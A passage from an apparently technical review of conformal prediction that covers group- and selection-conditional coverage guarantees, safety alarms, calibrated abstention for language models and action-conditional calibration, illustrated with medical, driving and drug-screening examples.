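The main version fits a single quantile regression and uses it for all new cases, which is much faster than refitting for each one. Its guarantee applies to the particular calibration set in use. With high probability, coverage in every group is within some error of the target. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of cases per group, which is the best possible rate, but the bound is very loose. With 10,000 calibration cases, a group that makes up 10% of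 them, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone allows an error of 28 percentage points. If the groups don't overlap, calibrating separately on that group's 1,000 cases gives 95% confidence in coverage of at least 93.8%.

The method did far better in practice than its bound guarantees. Bairaktari and colleagues predicted personal incomes in up to 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state and the state hidden from the system. Average coverage per state was closer to the target than with any competing method and stayed so as they added states, though the gap between the best- and worst-covered states grew for every method. A second test, on detecting toxic online comments, used 16 overlapping groups defined by the people mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic. Kandinsky prediction was the most accurate with more than about 500 calibration cases per group,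 but with 250, calibrating toxic and non-toxic comments separately worked better.

### Alarms that rarely miss a danger

Some systems need a guarantee for only one group, the situations that are about to become unsafe. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used Mondrian calibration in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to build alarms for drivers and for robots that pick up objects. A model predicts what will happen next and gives the situation a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. The alarm stays silent only if the new situation scores as safer than almost all past situations that turned out to be unsafe.

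With 39 unsafe examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the alarm sounds unless the new score is above the second-highest of the 39. If the new situation is unsafe, its score is equally likely to have any of 40 ranks, and the alarm stays silent only for the top two, so the chance of a missed alarm is 2/40, or 5%. The calculation uses only unsafe examples, so engineers can collect extra ones without invalidating the guarantee, as long as they represent the same kind of danger that the system will meet in use. Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% target.

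The driver alarm was tested on recorded trips from two driving datasets, with roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Average miss rates over 100 random splits were within one or two percentage points of the target, and on one dataset under 1% of safe situations set off the alarm. At a 5% target, the robot alarm missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of successful ones. At a 10% target, false alarms fell to 4%.

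Individual calibrations were less reliable than the averages. For a target miss rate of 6%, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014, which they call very low, but this is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from measuring the miss rate on a limited number of test cases. Even so, an alarm calibrated once on 50 dangerous situations could easily miss 10% of new ones.

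They also replaced the robot's safety score with random numbers. The alarm still met its target for missed failures, but it sounded for 90 to 95% of the successful grasps.

### The risk after silence

A driver who hears no alarm wants to know how likely it is that the situation is dangerous anyway. The guarantee gives the reverse, the chance of silence when there is danger. Converting one into the other requires the share of situations that are unsafe, π, and the false alarm rate, f. With a miss rate m,

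P(danger, given no alarm) = mπ / (mπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)).

For a 5% miss rate and 10% false alarms, this gives:

| Unsafe situations | Chance of danger after no alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% |

With the same alarm and the same guarantee, the risk that a situation is unsafe when the alarm doesn't sound is more than 90 times higher if half of all situations are unsafe than if 1% are. The guarantee holds whatever the share of unsafe situations, which makes the alarm convenient to calibrate but also means the guarantee can't bound this risk.

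In the extreme case, the random alarm is silent in 5% of unsafe situations and about 5% of safe ones, so the chance of danger after silence is π, the same as with no alarm. A safety case that relies on silence therefore needs evidence about π and f in addition to the guaranteed miss rate. The system's own decisions also determine which cases are silent, and this calibration does not control the error rate within a group selected that way.

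### Testing for uneven coverage

Even with a list of groups fixed in advance, coverage may be poor for a group nobody thought of. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) look for such groups by training a classifier to predict from the features whether a prediction set contains the outcome. They use test cases whose outcomes are known. If every patient had a 95% chance of coverage, no classifier could do better in the long run than always predicting 95%. A classifier that does better shows that conditional coverage fails.

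Suppose prediction sets have 100% coverage for half the patients and 90% for the other half. Predicting a 95% chance of coverage for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.0475, while a classifier that can tell the two halves apart gets 0.0450. Braun and colleagues recommend a different measure of error as the default. With that measure, the classifier's improvement over the constant prediction estimates the average distance between a patient's coverage and the target, which is 5 percentage points here. The classifier has to make its predictions on cases it wasn't trained on, since otherwise it could beat the constant prediction by memorising them.

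The test was tried on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how uncertain the outcome was. For sets whose conditional coverage missed the target by an average of 9.8 percentage points, the test estimated 9.1 points from 1,500 cases. For sets with perfect conditional coverage, it estimated about zero. A common alternative, which clusters similar cases and measures coverage in each cluster, gave 1.6 points for the flawed sets and 1.4 for the perfect ones. Another, which searches for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, found a slice with only 79% coverage even for the perfect sets.

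An improvement over the constant has to be larger than chance would explain, and even then it doesn't always mean that coverage is uneven. For example, if an unlucky calibration gives every patient 93% coverage, answering "93%" beats answering "95%".

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the estimate is only a lower bound on the true unevenness, up to sampling error. How close it comes depends on the classifier. On eight real datasets, the clustering approach detected less than half as much unevenness as modern classifiers did, so a system could pass with a weak classifier and fail with a stronger one. No classifier can find a group with too few test cases. If prediction sets are always wrong for a group that makes up one in 500 patients, a test set of 1,500 patients contains about three of them. The test also can't detect differences that depend on something the system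 doesn't record.

When the test finds a problem, the obvious fix is to add the affected group to the list and recalibrate. The guarantee then no longer strictly applies, because the list now depends partly on the data. Gibbs and colleagues think small adjustments like this are probably acceptable, but in a safety-critical system, recalibrating on fresh data would avoid the doubt.

### Hard questions for language models

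A single threshold can give a group much lower coverage than the overall figure suggests. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, had a language model generate several answers to each question and a second model score them. The prediction set contains the answers whose scores pass a threshold and is meant to include at least one correct answer. In a simulation with a 90% target, a single threshold had 90.2% coverage overall but only 57.4% for the hardest tenth of the questions.

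Conditional factuality control, a method by Ye and colleagues, applies the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to this problem. Each calibration question is given the score of its best-scoring correct answer, and the threshold is looser for questions estimated to be harder. In the simulation, this raised coverage in the worst group to 88.7% and made the sets slightly smaller on average.

On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, worst-group coverage rose from 79.9% to 88.5% at a 95% target, and the average set shrank from 4.7 answers to 2.4. But keeping one answer per problem gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group, so most of the benefit on these problems was available without conformal prediction sets.

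On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the version that Ye and colleagues present as the most efficient did worse. It drops some of the answers that pass the threshold, a step the coverage theorem doesn't allow for. Its overall coverage was 76.2%, against a target of 80%. In the worse of two difficulty groups, coverage was 65.4%, almost the same as with a single threshold. A version that kept all the answers that passed and added a small safety margin reached 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse group. Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a single calibration set, but it applies to coverage over all questions together, not within each difficulty group. If every generated answer to a question is wrong, no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct one.

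The gains on TriviaQA also depended on how the method measured difficulty. At a 70% target, coverage in the worse group was 69% when the regression used the same two groups as the evaluation. It was 53% and 57% with two other measures of difficulty, and 49% with a single threshold. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response*, make a related objection that the simple linear models in earlier methods for checking language models' claims fail to capture complicated group structures. Unlisted groups did benefit in the crime data, where they closely resembled the listed ones, but the TriviaQA results suggest that they won't always.

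## Guarantees for the cases a system selects

In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) looked for drugs against HIV among thousands of molecules, only 3% of which were active. They built conformal prediction sets from a deep-learning model and picked the molecules whose set contained only the label "active". More than 35% of the picks were inactive with a coverage target of 99%, and about 80% with a target of 90%, even though overall coverage stayed close to the target in both cases.

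At 90% coverage, about nine in ten prediction sets contained both labels, so they were certain to include the correct one. The other tenth of the molecules had the set {active}. Only 3% of all molecules were active, so at most three in ten of the molecules with this set could have been active, however well the model ranked them.

Whether a case is among "the model's most promising cases" depends partly on the model's mistakes, unlike membership in a group that a hospital lists in advance, such as women or people over 70. A molecule can rank near the top because it is active or because the model overestimates its activity, so overestimates are more common among top-ranked molecules than elsewhere. Similarly, a short prediction interval may mean that an outcome is easy to predict or that the model underestimates how much it varies. Most calibration cases would not have been selected, so their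 errors are a poor guide to the errors among selected cases.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, set out the guarantee that such a system needs, selection-conditional coverage:

P(outcome in the set, given that the system selected the case) ≥ 1 − α.

Unlike coverage for every exact combination of features, this is achievable, because it concerns only the group that the selection rule picks out.

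### Act on one answer, refer the rest

Many proposed systems act automatically if the prediction set contains only one label and otherwise refer the case to a person. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that one-label sets are often the most desirable result, and presents a method that produces them more often while keeping overall coverage on target.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate of this rule when there are only two labels. A set with both labels never misses and an empty set always does. All other misses must therefore fall on the one-label sets. If the overall miss rate is exactly α,

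error rate among one-label sets = (α − P(empty set)) / P(one-label set).

The following counts are invented. A clinic tests 1,000 patients for a disease with 95% coverage:

| Prediction set | Patients | Misses | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 200 | 50 | The system acts |
| Both labels | 800 | 0 | A doctor decides |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | |

Suppose a system refers 800 of 1,000 patients and handles the other 200 alone. Its prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of all patients, but if all 50 misses are among the 200 it handles alone, it is wrong for 25% of them. If 20 of the referred patients had empty sets, those sets would account for 20 of the 50 misses, and the error rate among automated cases would be 15%.

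A weak model has a higher error rate on its one-label sets because it reaches 95% coverage mostly by giving both labels. Those two-label sets always contain the true label, so its misses fall on the few cases it automates. A better model that gave one-label sets to 800 of 1,000 patients, at the same coverage and with no empty sets, would have an error rate of 6.25% on them. With more than two labels, larger sets can miss too, so α/P(one-label set) is only an upper limit on this error rate.

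A clinic can estimate this error rate before it learns any outcomes by counting the sets of each size. If n patients produce e empty sets and s one-label sets, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used inconsistent formulas or had overlooked that a system calibrated only once may not have a miss rate of exactly α. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the system automates a fifth of its cases, the error rate among those cases has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

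Raising α doesn't always increase automation. As α rises, two-label sets first become one-label sets, but later one-label sets become empty. On a dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade, a simple nearest-neighbour model never produced one-label sets for more than about 40% of cases, so it had to refer about 60% or more.

A published error rate can understate how often automated actions are wrong if it is calculated over all cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents whose one-answer sets trigger automated action. It reports that at α = 0.05 the conformal step introduced wrong one-answer sets in only 2 of 4,158 cases. The 4,158 cases include those the system didn't automate, and the 2 errors exclude another 586 in which the agents had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. The error rate of the automated actions would be the number of wrong one-answer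 sets from any cause, divided by the number of one-answer sets.

### Calibrating on cases that the rule would also have picked

Jin and Ren's method, JOMI (Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference), keeps the selection and recalculates the prediction sets of the selected cases:

1. Run the selection rule on the new cases.
2. For each selected case, take the calibration cases one at a time. Swap the calibration case with the selected case and run the rule again. If the rule now selects the calibration case in the other's place, put it in the reference set.
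3. Apply split conformal prediction to the selected case, using only the scores in the reference set.

Suppose a hospital has five new patients with predicted risks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and selects the two highest. If a calibration patient with a risk of 0.65 replaced either selected patient, they would also be in the top two, so they belong in the reference set. A calibration patient with a risk of 0.55 does not belong, because the patient with a risk of 0.6 would be selected instead. The reference set therefore consists of every calibration patient with a risk above 0.6.

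If the rule also uses the outcomes of calibration cases, step 2 has to be repeated for each candidate outcome of the new case. This applies to the act-or-refer rule, because whether a set has one element depends on a threshold computed from those outcomes.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary coverage. Suppose we pool the selected case with the calibration cases and don't know which one was new. Given that the new case was selected, each member of the reference set is as likely to have been the new case as the selected case itself. The usual ranking argument then gives selection-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α. If no scores tie, this coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1/(r + 1), where r is the size of the reference set.

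The selection rule must give the same result whatever the order of the calibration cases. It can be very complicated, and may even solve an optimisation problem under a budget, but it cannot give more weight to the most recent calibration patients. The rule must also be explicit enough to run again on swapped data, which rules out relying on a doctor's intuition about whom to treat first.

Some selection rules don't need these methods. If the system selects every case whose predicted risk is above a cut-off fixed in advance, the selected cases form a group, and calibrating that group separately is enough. A hospital could make the act-or-refer rule work this way by splitting its calibration data. It would use one half to set the threshold that decides which sets have one element, and the other half to calibrate the selected cases. Each step would then use fewer cases.

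In general, JOMI may have to run the selection rule once for every combination of new case, calibration case and candidate outcome. With 2,000 new cases and 3,000 calibration cases, that means up to six million runs per candidate outcome. Jin and Ren found shortcuts for common rules. When the rule picks a fixed number of top-scoring cases, as in the example above, one pass through the data finds the reference set for all of them.

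### When few reference cases remain

A more selective rule leaves a smaller reference set, and the usual minimum of 19 cases for 95% coverage applies to that set. With 1,000 calibration cases, a rule that selects the top 1% leaves only about ten reference cases, so every selected case gets a prediction set containing all possible outcomes. A system that acts only in rare, extreme situations therefore needs a very large calibration set, or extra calibration cases from those situations.

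Even with enough reference cases, recalibration can change a prediction set so that it no longer meets the criterion used to select the case. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 30 images of vehicles, aircraft and birds. Ordinary conformal sets missed the true label of three images, or 10%. Nine sets contained all three labels, and discarding these as uninformative left 3 misses in 21 sets, or 14.3%. Recalibrating with JOMI reduced this to 2 misses in 21, but made five of the sets uninformative.

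Discarding those five as well would be a new selection. A set of all three labels can't miss, so both misses would be among the remaining 16 sets, making the miss rate 12.5%. The same happens with the act-or-refer rule. JOMI's guarantee covers all the cases that originally had one-label sets, but it no longer holds if the system then acts only on those whose new set still has one label.

### Experiments with drugs and intensive-care patients

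Jin and Ren tested JOMI on 41,127 compounds from HIV screening. They trained a small neural network on 20% of them, split the rest equally between calibration and testing, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The rule selected between 20 and 15,000 compounds with the highest or lowest predicted activity.

Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target coverage for the selected compounds, and the direction of the error depended on the score. With a common score called APS, coverage was too low for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and higher than necessary for those with the highest. With a simpler score based on the predicted probability, the pattern reversed. A user would therefore struggle to guess which selections have too little coverage. JOMI met the target with both scores. Its coverage with APS was somewhat higher than the target, but a randomised version removed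 this excess.

Jin and Ren also selected drugs under a development budget, using 2,500 compounds for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The dataset contained no development costs, so they generated them with a formula. The experiment is therefore a better test of the mathematics than of real drug budgets. JOMI's coverage was again close to the target.

The health experiment used hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database to predict how many days patients would spend in intensive care. It had 3,000 calibration patients, 2,000 test patients and 500 runs. One rule selected patients whose preliminary interval was at most five days wide, as a hospital might do if it treated short intervals as reliable. Ordinary intervals missed too often for these patients. JOMI reached the target miss rate by widening the intervals, which means some of the apparently precise predictions had been too precise.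 Another rule selected patients whose interval ended before day six. Ordinary intervals again missed too often when the target miss rate was low, and JOMI corrected them.

### The false coverage rate

Another way to measure errors after selection is the false coverage rate. For a batch of new cases, it is

E[(number of selected cases whose set misses) / (number of selected cases)],

where a batch with no selected cases counts as zero.

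For a single new case, the false coverage rate is the probability that the system selects the case and its prediction set misses the true outcome. This can't exceed the probability that the set misses, so any method with marginal coverage of at least 1 − α already keeps the rate at or below α. Suppose a system acts on 5% of patients and its prediction sets miss for all of them. Its false coverage rate for a single patient is 5%, although its selection-conditional coverage is zero.

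With larger batches, the two measures can disagree in the other direction. Suppose a system automates one case on half of all days and gets it wrong, and automates 99 cases on the other days and gets them all right. Over many days, 1% of automated cases are wrong, but the false coverage rate, which is the average of the daily error rates, is 50%. JOMI can control both measures if it also requires each swap to leave the number of selected cases unchanged, though this requirement may shrink the reference set.

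Jin and Candès controlled a rate of this kind in their search for HIV drugs. Their method gives each new molecule a p-value, which is essentially the share of calibration molecules that are inactive but have a predicted activity at least as high as the new molecule's. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. To keep the expected share of inactive picks below q among m molecules, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and picks the k molecules with the smallest p-values.

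For example, with 1,000 molecules and q = 10%, the method can pick 20 if the 20th-smallest p-value is at most 0.002. On average, at most two inactive molecules in 1,000 have p-values that low, which is 10% of the 20 picked. In the HIV experiment, the share of inactive picks was almost exactly at the target. The method also found many more active molecules than a stricter correction that raised the coverage of every set.

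Li and colleagues extended this approach to prediction sets in general. Their method, SCIP, first gives each case an acceptable set, such as the single most probable label. It then scores how trustworthy each set is and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which to report. On the 30 images, SCIP reported 21 informative sets with two misses, while an earlier method, InfoSP, reported 12 with one miss.

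SCIP helps an act-or-refer system by limiting the number of automated cases instead of enlarging their sets, so every reported set still has one label. It suits a laboratory that can screen thousands of molecules together, but a robot or an emergency department has to decide about each case as it arrives. For a batch of one, controlling the false coverage rate adds nothing to marginal coverage.

### Choosing the smallest of several sets

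A system may also select among prediction sets for the same case. Suppose ten models each produce a set with 95% coverage, and the system uses the smallest one for each patient. The selected sets may have less than 95% coverage, since a set can be small because it leaves out the true answer.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how choosing the smallest prediction set can eliminate coverage. For each patient, one model chosen at random returns an empty set and the others return every possible outcome. With 20 models, each has exactly 95% coverage, but the smallest set never contains the true outcome. Even if ten models fail independently, each returning an empty set 5% of the time and every outcome otherwise, the smallest set misses the true outcome for about 40% of patients.

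Their solution is to choose partly at random, so that the choice depends less on the set sizes. Fix a probability bᵢ for each model in advance. After seeing the sizes, the rule may pick model i with any probability pᵢ up to c × bᵢ, for some factor c. If each model misses at most a share α of the time,

P(chosen set misses) = sum over i of E[pᵢ × 1(set i misses)] ≤ c × (sum over i of bᵢα) = cα,

where 1(…) is 1 if the set misses and 0 otherwise. With ten models, equal bᵢ and c = 2, no model can have more than a 20% chance, so the rule chooses among the five smallest sets. Each model needs 97.5% coverage to guarantee 95% after the choice. Always taking the smallest set corresponds to c = 10 and requires 99.5% from each model.

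Hegazy and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of the bᵢ, no rule with the same limits gives smaller sets on average. Because the rule is random, two identical patients can get different sets, which is a drawback in medicine. A non-random version takes a weighted vote among the sets, but its guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate is twice as high.

Split conformal prediction can avoid the extra factor. A system uses separate data to estimate the set sizes and choose a model for each case, including each calibration case. It then ranks each calibration case's score under the model chosen for that case, and uses these ranks instead of the scores in a final calibration. The usual guarantee of 1 − α holds because the choice of model doesn't depend on the calibration data.

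In tests with a 90% target, this version had coverage close to 90% and the shortest average intervals, both on simulated data and on three public datasets. The simpler randomised rules had more coverage than necessary, and on bicycle-hire data their intervals were longer than those of competing methods. Hegazy and colleagues trained each model on only part of the feature space so that different models would do well in different regions, which favoured choosing case by case. The guarantee is still an average over all patients, so a system that acts only when the chosen set has one label needs a further correction.

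### Language models that decline to answer

A language model that answers some questions and declines the rest is an act-or-refer system without prediction sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method for controlling the error rate among the answers such a model gives. The method assigns each answer an uncertainty score and shows the answer only if the score is at most a threshold t.

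For each threshold t on a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, the method counts the accepted and the wrong answers in the calibration data and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. It then uses the largest t whose bound is at most α, or reports that none qualifies. Each of the K bounds must hold with probability 1 − δ/K. If the questions are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the method either finds no threshold or finds one whose error rate among accepted answers is at most α. Unlike JOMI's guarantee, which averages over calibration sets, this guarantee applies to a single calibration.

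Certifying a 5% error rate with 95% confidence at a single threshold requires at least 59 accepted calibration answers, all of them correct. With 100 candidate thresholds, the minimum rises to 149. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the minimum is 2,995 even with a single threshold.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven fairly small, older models on 100 random splits of the data. These are some of the results on TriviaQA, with a 5% target and an exact confidence bound:

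| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Error rate among accepted answers | Share answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |

LLaMA made more errors than the largest Qwen model when both answered everything, but it could answer more questions at the 5% target. The number of questions a model can answer at that target therefore depends on how well its uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as on its accuracy. An answer counted as right if it was similar enough to a reference answer by an automatic measure, so the guarantee depends on how well that measure identifies correct answers.

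The theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because Dong and Shinnou tested every uncertainty score in the calibration data as a threshold, rather than a list fixed in advance, and didn't divide δ by the number of thresholds. They then used the largest threshold that passed. Average error rates still stayed below 5% in all but two cases, Vicuna-7B in the table and Vicuna-13B on a test of common-sense reasoning. For Vicuna-13B on that test, 86 of the 100 splits had no valid threshold, and the error rate in the other 14 averaged 5.5%.

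Selection may explain these exceptions too. When a model is barely good enough, the splits that pass tend to be those whose calibration data happened to make it look better than it is. The theorem limits how often a calibration both passes and has too high an error rate, but it doesn't limit the share of passing calibrations whose error rate is too high. If δ is 5% and only 14% of calibrations pass, more than a third of those could have error rates above the target without contradicting the theorem. An engineer who keeps collecting new calibration samples until one passes would lose the guarantee entirely.

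Some questions have no correct answer, and a model should decline those too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that a threshold on how answerable a question seems can't control ordinary wrong answers. With such a threshold, the upper bounds on the rate of wrong answers were still between 31 and 47% for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The proposed system therefore answers only if the question seems answerable and the model is confident, and it certifies the two error rates separately. Every version failed certification for Qwen2.5-3B, where one accepted unanswerable question in 28 put one upper bound at 16%.

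A better selector can make the same model more useful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a separate selector let the model Qwen3-14B answer more TriviaQA questions than a calibrated filter did, with a lower error rate among the answers. The paper does not treat this as evidence that abstention is reliable across datasets, where different questions can change both which answers the selector accepts and how often those answers are wrong.

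## Guarantees for each action a system takes

When Zhu and colleagues ran Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) on the chest X-ray task at α = 0.05, its prediction sets contained the true label for 95.3% of patients, slightly above the 95% target. RAC assigned No Action to 31% of patients, and the published figures imply that about 12.9% of those patients were ill. This group included roughly 85% of the patients whose prediction sets omitted the true label.

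A marginal guarantee allows this. For the patients who get action a, as for any other group, it ensures only that

P(miss, given action a) ≤ α / P(a).

For the actions that RAC took, the limits are:

| Action | Share of patients | Highest miss rate that a 95% average allows |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 30.94% | 16.2% |
| Antibiotics | 0.68% | 100% |
| Additional Testing | 68.38% | 7.3% |

At α = 0.05, an action that the system takes in fewer than 5% of cases could fail every time. In medicine and driving, the rare actions are often the drastic ones, such as surgery or emergency braking.

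To keep the miss rate for Antibiotics at or below 5% by lowering α for everyone, the hospital would have to set α to 0.00034, which requires at least 2,940 calibration cases and makes nearly every set larger. Larger sets would also change how often the system prescribes antibiotics, so the hospital would have to recalculate α.

### What the stronger guarantee requires

Zhu and colleagues call a policy action-conditionally safe if, for every action a that it takes,

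P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X), given a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α.

As before, a(X) is the chosen action and ν(X) its certificate, the utility promised in advance. The corresponding requirement for prediction sets is action-conditional coverage:

P(Y is in C(X), given that the max-min action for C(X) is a) ≥ 1 − α.

Averaging either condition over the actions gives back the marginal version, so both are stricter than what RAC guarantees.

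In the X-ray task, the max-min rule chooses three of the four actions for only one prediction set each: No Action for {Normal}, Antibiotics for {Pneumonia} and Quarantine for {COVID-19}. Action-conditional coverage of 95% therefore means that at least 95% of the patients sent home are healthy, and at least 95% of those who get antibiotics have pneumonia. A doctor would want to know this before acting on the system's advice. The driver and robot alarms described earlier have the reverse guarantee, which concerns how often the alarm sounds when there is danger.

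The condition doesn't restrict actions that the system never takes. A system that orders tests for every patient, without using the X-ray, satisfies the condition at any α and has a certificate of 4.

### The sets decide who is in each group

Methods for groups fixed in advance don't apply here, because the prediction sets determine the action each patient receives, and that action determines the patient's group. Changing the sets to improve coverage in a group also changes which patients are in it.

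The X-ray task is an extreme case of this. Adding any label to the set {Normal} changes the action from No Action to Additional Testing, so the system can improve coverage in the No Action group only by moving the riskier patients out of it.

Suppose the clinic from the earlier sections can tell that some of its clear X-rays are clearer than others:

| X-ray | Patients | Chance that the patient is healthy |
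|---|---|---|
| Very clear | 300 | 97% |
| Fairly clear | 300 | 89% |
| Ambiguous | 600 | 55% |

If everyone with a clear X-ray gets No Action, 42 of those 600 patients are ill, or 7%. If the clinic instead tests everyone whose X-ray is only fairly clear, No Action goes to the 300 patients with very clear X-rays, of whom 9 are ill, or 3%. If it also gives No Action to 100 of the patients with fairly clear X-rays, 20 of the 400 are ill, or exactly 5%. This last arrangement lowers the average certificate over all 1,200 patients from 7 to 6.

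Jin and Ren's method for selected cases doesn't solve this, because a recalibrated set may lead to a different action from the one that put the patient in the group.

A hospital can avoid this circularity by using half of its calibration data to fix a policy, for example by running RAC, and the other half to calibrate a certificate for each action separately. This works because the policy groups patients by action in a way that doesn't depend on the second half of the data. In the original clinic, where 7% of patients with clear X-rays were ill, the certificate for No Action would drop from 10 to about 1, because 96% of these patients have a utility of at least 1. This certificate is valid, but it is lower than the certificate of 4 for tests, which shows that No Action was a bad choice. If the hospital then changes its policy, the groups change too, and in general it needs fresh data to calibrate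 their certificates.

Some systems avoid this circularity because their actions don't depend on the prediction set. In *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), van der Laan and Alaa consider decisions based on a point prediction, and aim for intervals that have the target coverage among cases with the same point prediction. If the action depends only on that prediction, the coverage also holds for each action. The max-min rule's action depends on the set, so it needs another way to guarantee coverage for each action.

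### Why the equivalence holds in only one direction

Kiyani and colleagues' main theorem, that the best prediction sets and the best safe policy reach the same average certificate, extends only partly to guarantees for each action. They had expected most of their results to extend.

The result still holds in one direction, because sets with action-conditional coverage always lead to an action-conditionally safe policy. If the true outcome is in the set, the utility of the max-min action is at least its certificate. This is true for every patient, so it is also true among the patients who get action a.

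The other half started with a safe policy and gave each case the set of outcomes for which the certificate holds. Applying the max-min rule to these sets could change the action, but this did no harm, because the certificate was at least as high and marginal coverage doesn't depend on the action. Action-conditional coverage does depend on it, because changing a patient's action moves the patient into another group, whose miss rate may then be too high. When groups are fixed in advance, patients can't move between them, and Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to this case.

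Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions: a safe default that is moderately good under every outcome, and a specialised action that is best for a few easy cases and poor for the rest. A policy that can choose freely takes the specialised action only in the easy cases. A system that acts on prediction sets must also guarantee coverage among the cases where its sets lead it to take that action. It may therefore need larger sets for cases near the boundary, or have to take the default action in them.

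This conveys the difficulty, but it doesn't by itself prove that sets do worse. With full knowledge of the data, someone could give small sets to the easy cases alone and get the same decisions as the free policy. A real gap appears if the free policy takes an action that the max-min rule would reject. In this invented example, the utilities are:

| Condition | Standard treatment | Specialised treatment |
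|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Half the patients are easy cases who certainly have condition A. The other half are hard cases who have B with probability 90% and C with probability 10%. A policy gives everyone the specialised treatment, with a certificate of 10 for the easy cases and 4 for the hard ones. The certificate fails only for patients with C, who make up 5% of everyone treated, so the policy is action-conditionally safe at α = 0.05. Its average certificate is 7.

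The corresponding sets are {A} for the easy cases and {A, B} for the hard ones. But for {A, B}, the max-min rule chooses the standard treatment, whose worst utility is 5 instead of 4, so all the hard cases move to that treatment, where 10% of certificates fail. Adding C to the sets of half the hard cases lowers the failure rate to 5%, but it also lowers the average certificate to 6.5, and no choice of non-empty sets brings that average back to 7.

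Losing the equivalence matters little here. The free policy gives the hard cases a treatment that is worse for them whichever condition they have, and it meets the requirement only because their failures are averaged with the easy cases' successes. A guarantee for each action can therefore favor a policy that gives risky patients the same treatment as patients who usually do well. The max-min rule prevents this in the example because it never chooses an action that is worse under every outcome in the set.

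### One threshold per action

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, Action-Conditional Risk-Averse Calibration (AC-RAC), modifies RAC. For each case, RAC picks the coverage level t that maximises θ(x, t) + βt, where θ(x, t) is the highest certificate available at that level and β rewards coverage equally for all cases. AC-RAC replaces β with a separate number λₐ for each action and maximises

θ(x, t) + λₐ(t − (1 − α)),

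where a is the best action at coverage level t. A case with coverage above 1 − α raises the score of its action, and one with coverage below 1 − α lowers it.

In the clinic with three kinds of X-ray, let λ be the number for No Action. Tests never fall short of their certificate of 4, so their own number can stay at zero. The scores are then:

| X-ray | Score with No Action | Score with tests | The clinic orders tests if |
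|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear | 10 + 0.02λ | 4 | never |
| Fairly clear | 10 − 0.06λ | 4 | λ is above 100 |
| Ambiguous | 10 − 0.40λ | 4 | λ is above 15 |

Raising λ removes the riskiest patients from the No Action group first and keeps the safest ones in it. (At exactly 100, the two choices tie for the fairly clear X-rays, and the clinic can split those patients as before.)

To calibrate these numbers, AC-RAC uses an action-specific score, which is the smallest λₐ at which outcome y would be in the set for features x if the action were a. A high score means the outcome is hard to reconcile with the action. When the sets lead to action a, the true outcome is in the set exactly when λₐ is at least its score. Choosing the λ's is therefore similar to the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues use for fixed groups, and AC-RAC minimises the same pinball loss.

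For a new case, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a candidate label, and add the new case to the n calibration cases as if that label were the true one.
2. Set every λₐ to zero, and work out the action and prediction set of all n + 1 cases.
3. For each action, compute the coverage among the cases that currently get it. If coverage is below 1 − α, raise λₐ. If it is above, lower λₐ, but never below zero. The size of the change is proportional to the gap and to the share of cases that get the action.
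4. Work out all the actions and sets again with the new values, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Keep the candidate label if the new case's set now contains it.
6. After trying every label, apply the max-min rule to the labels kept.

This takes much more computation than RAC because the algorithm runs the whole loop for every candidate label. The computation is manageable with four labels and a few thousand calibration cases, and the classifier has to process each image only once.

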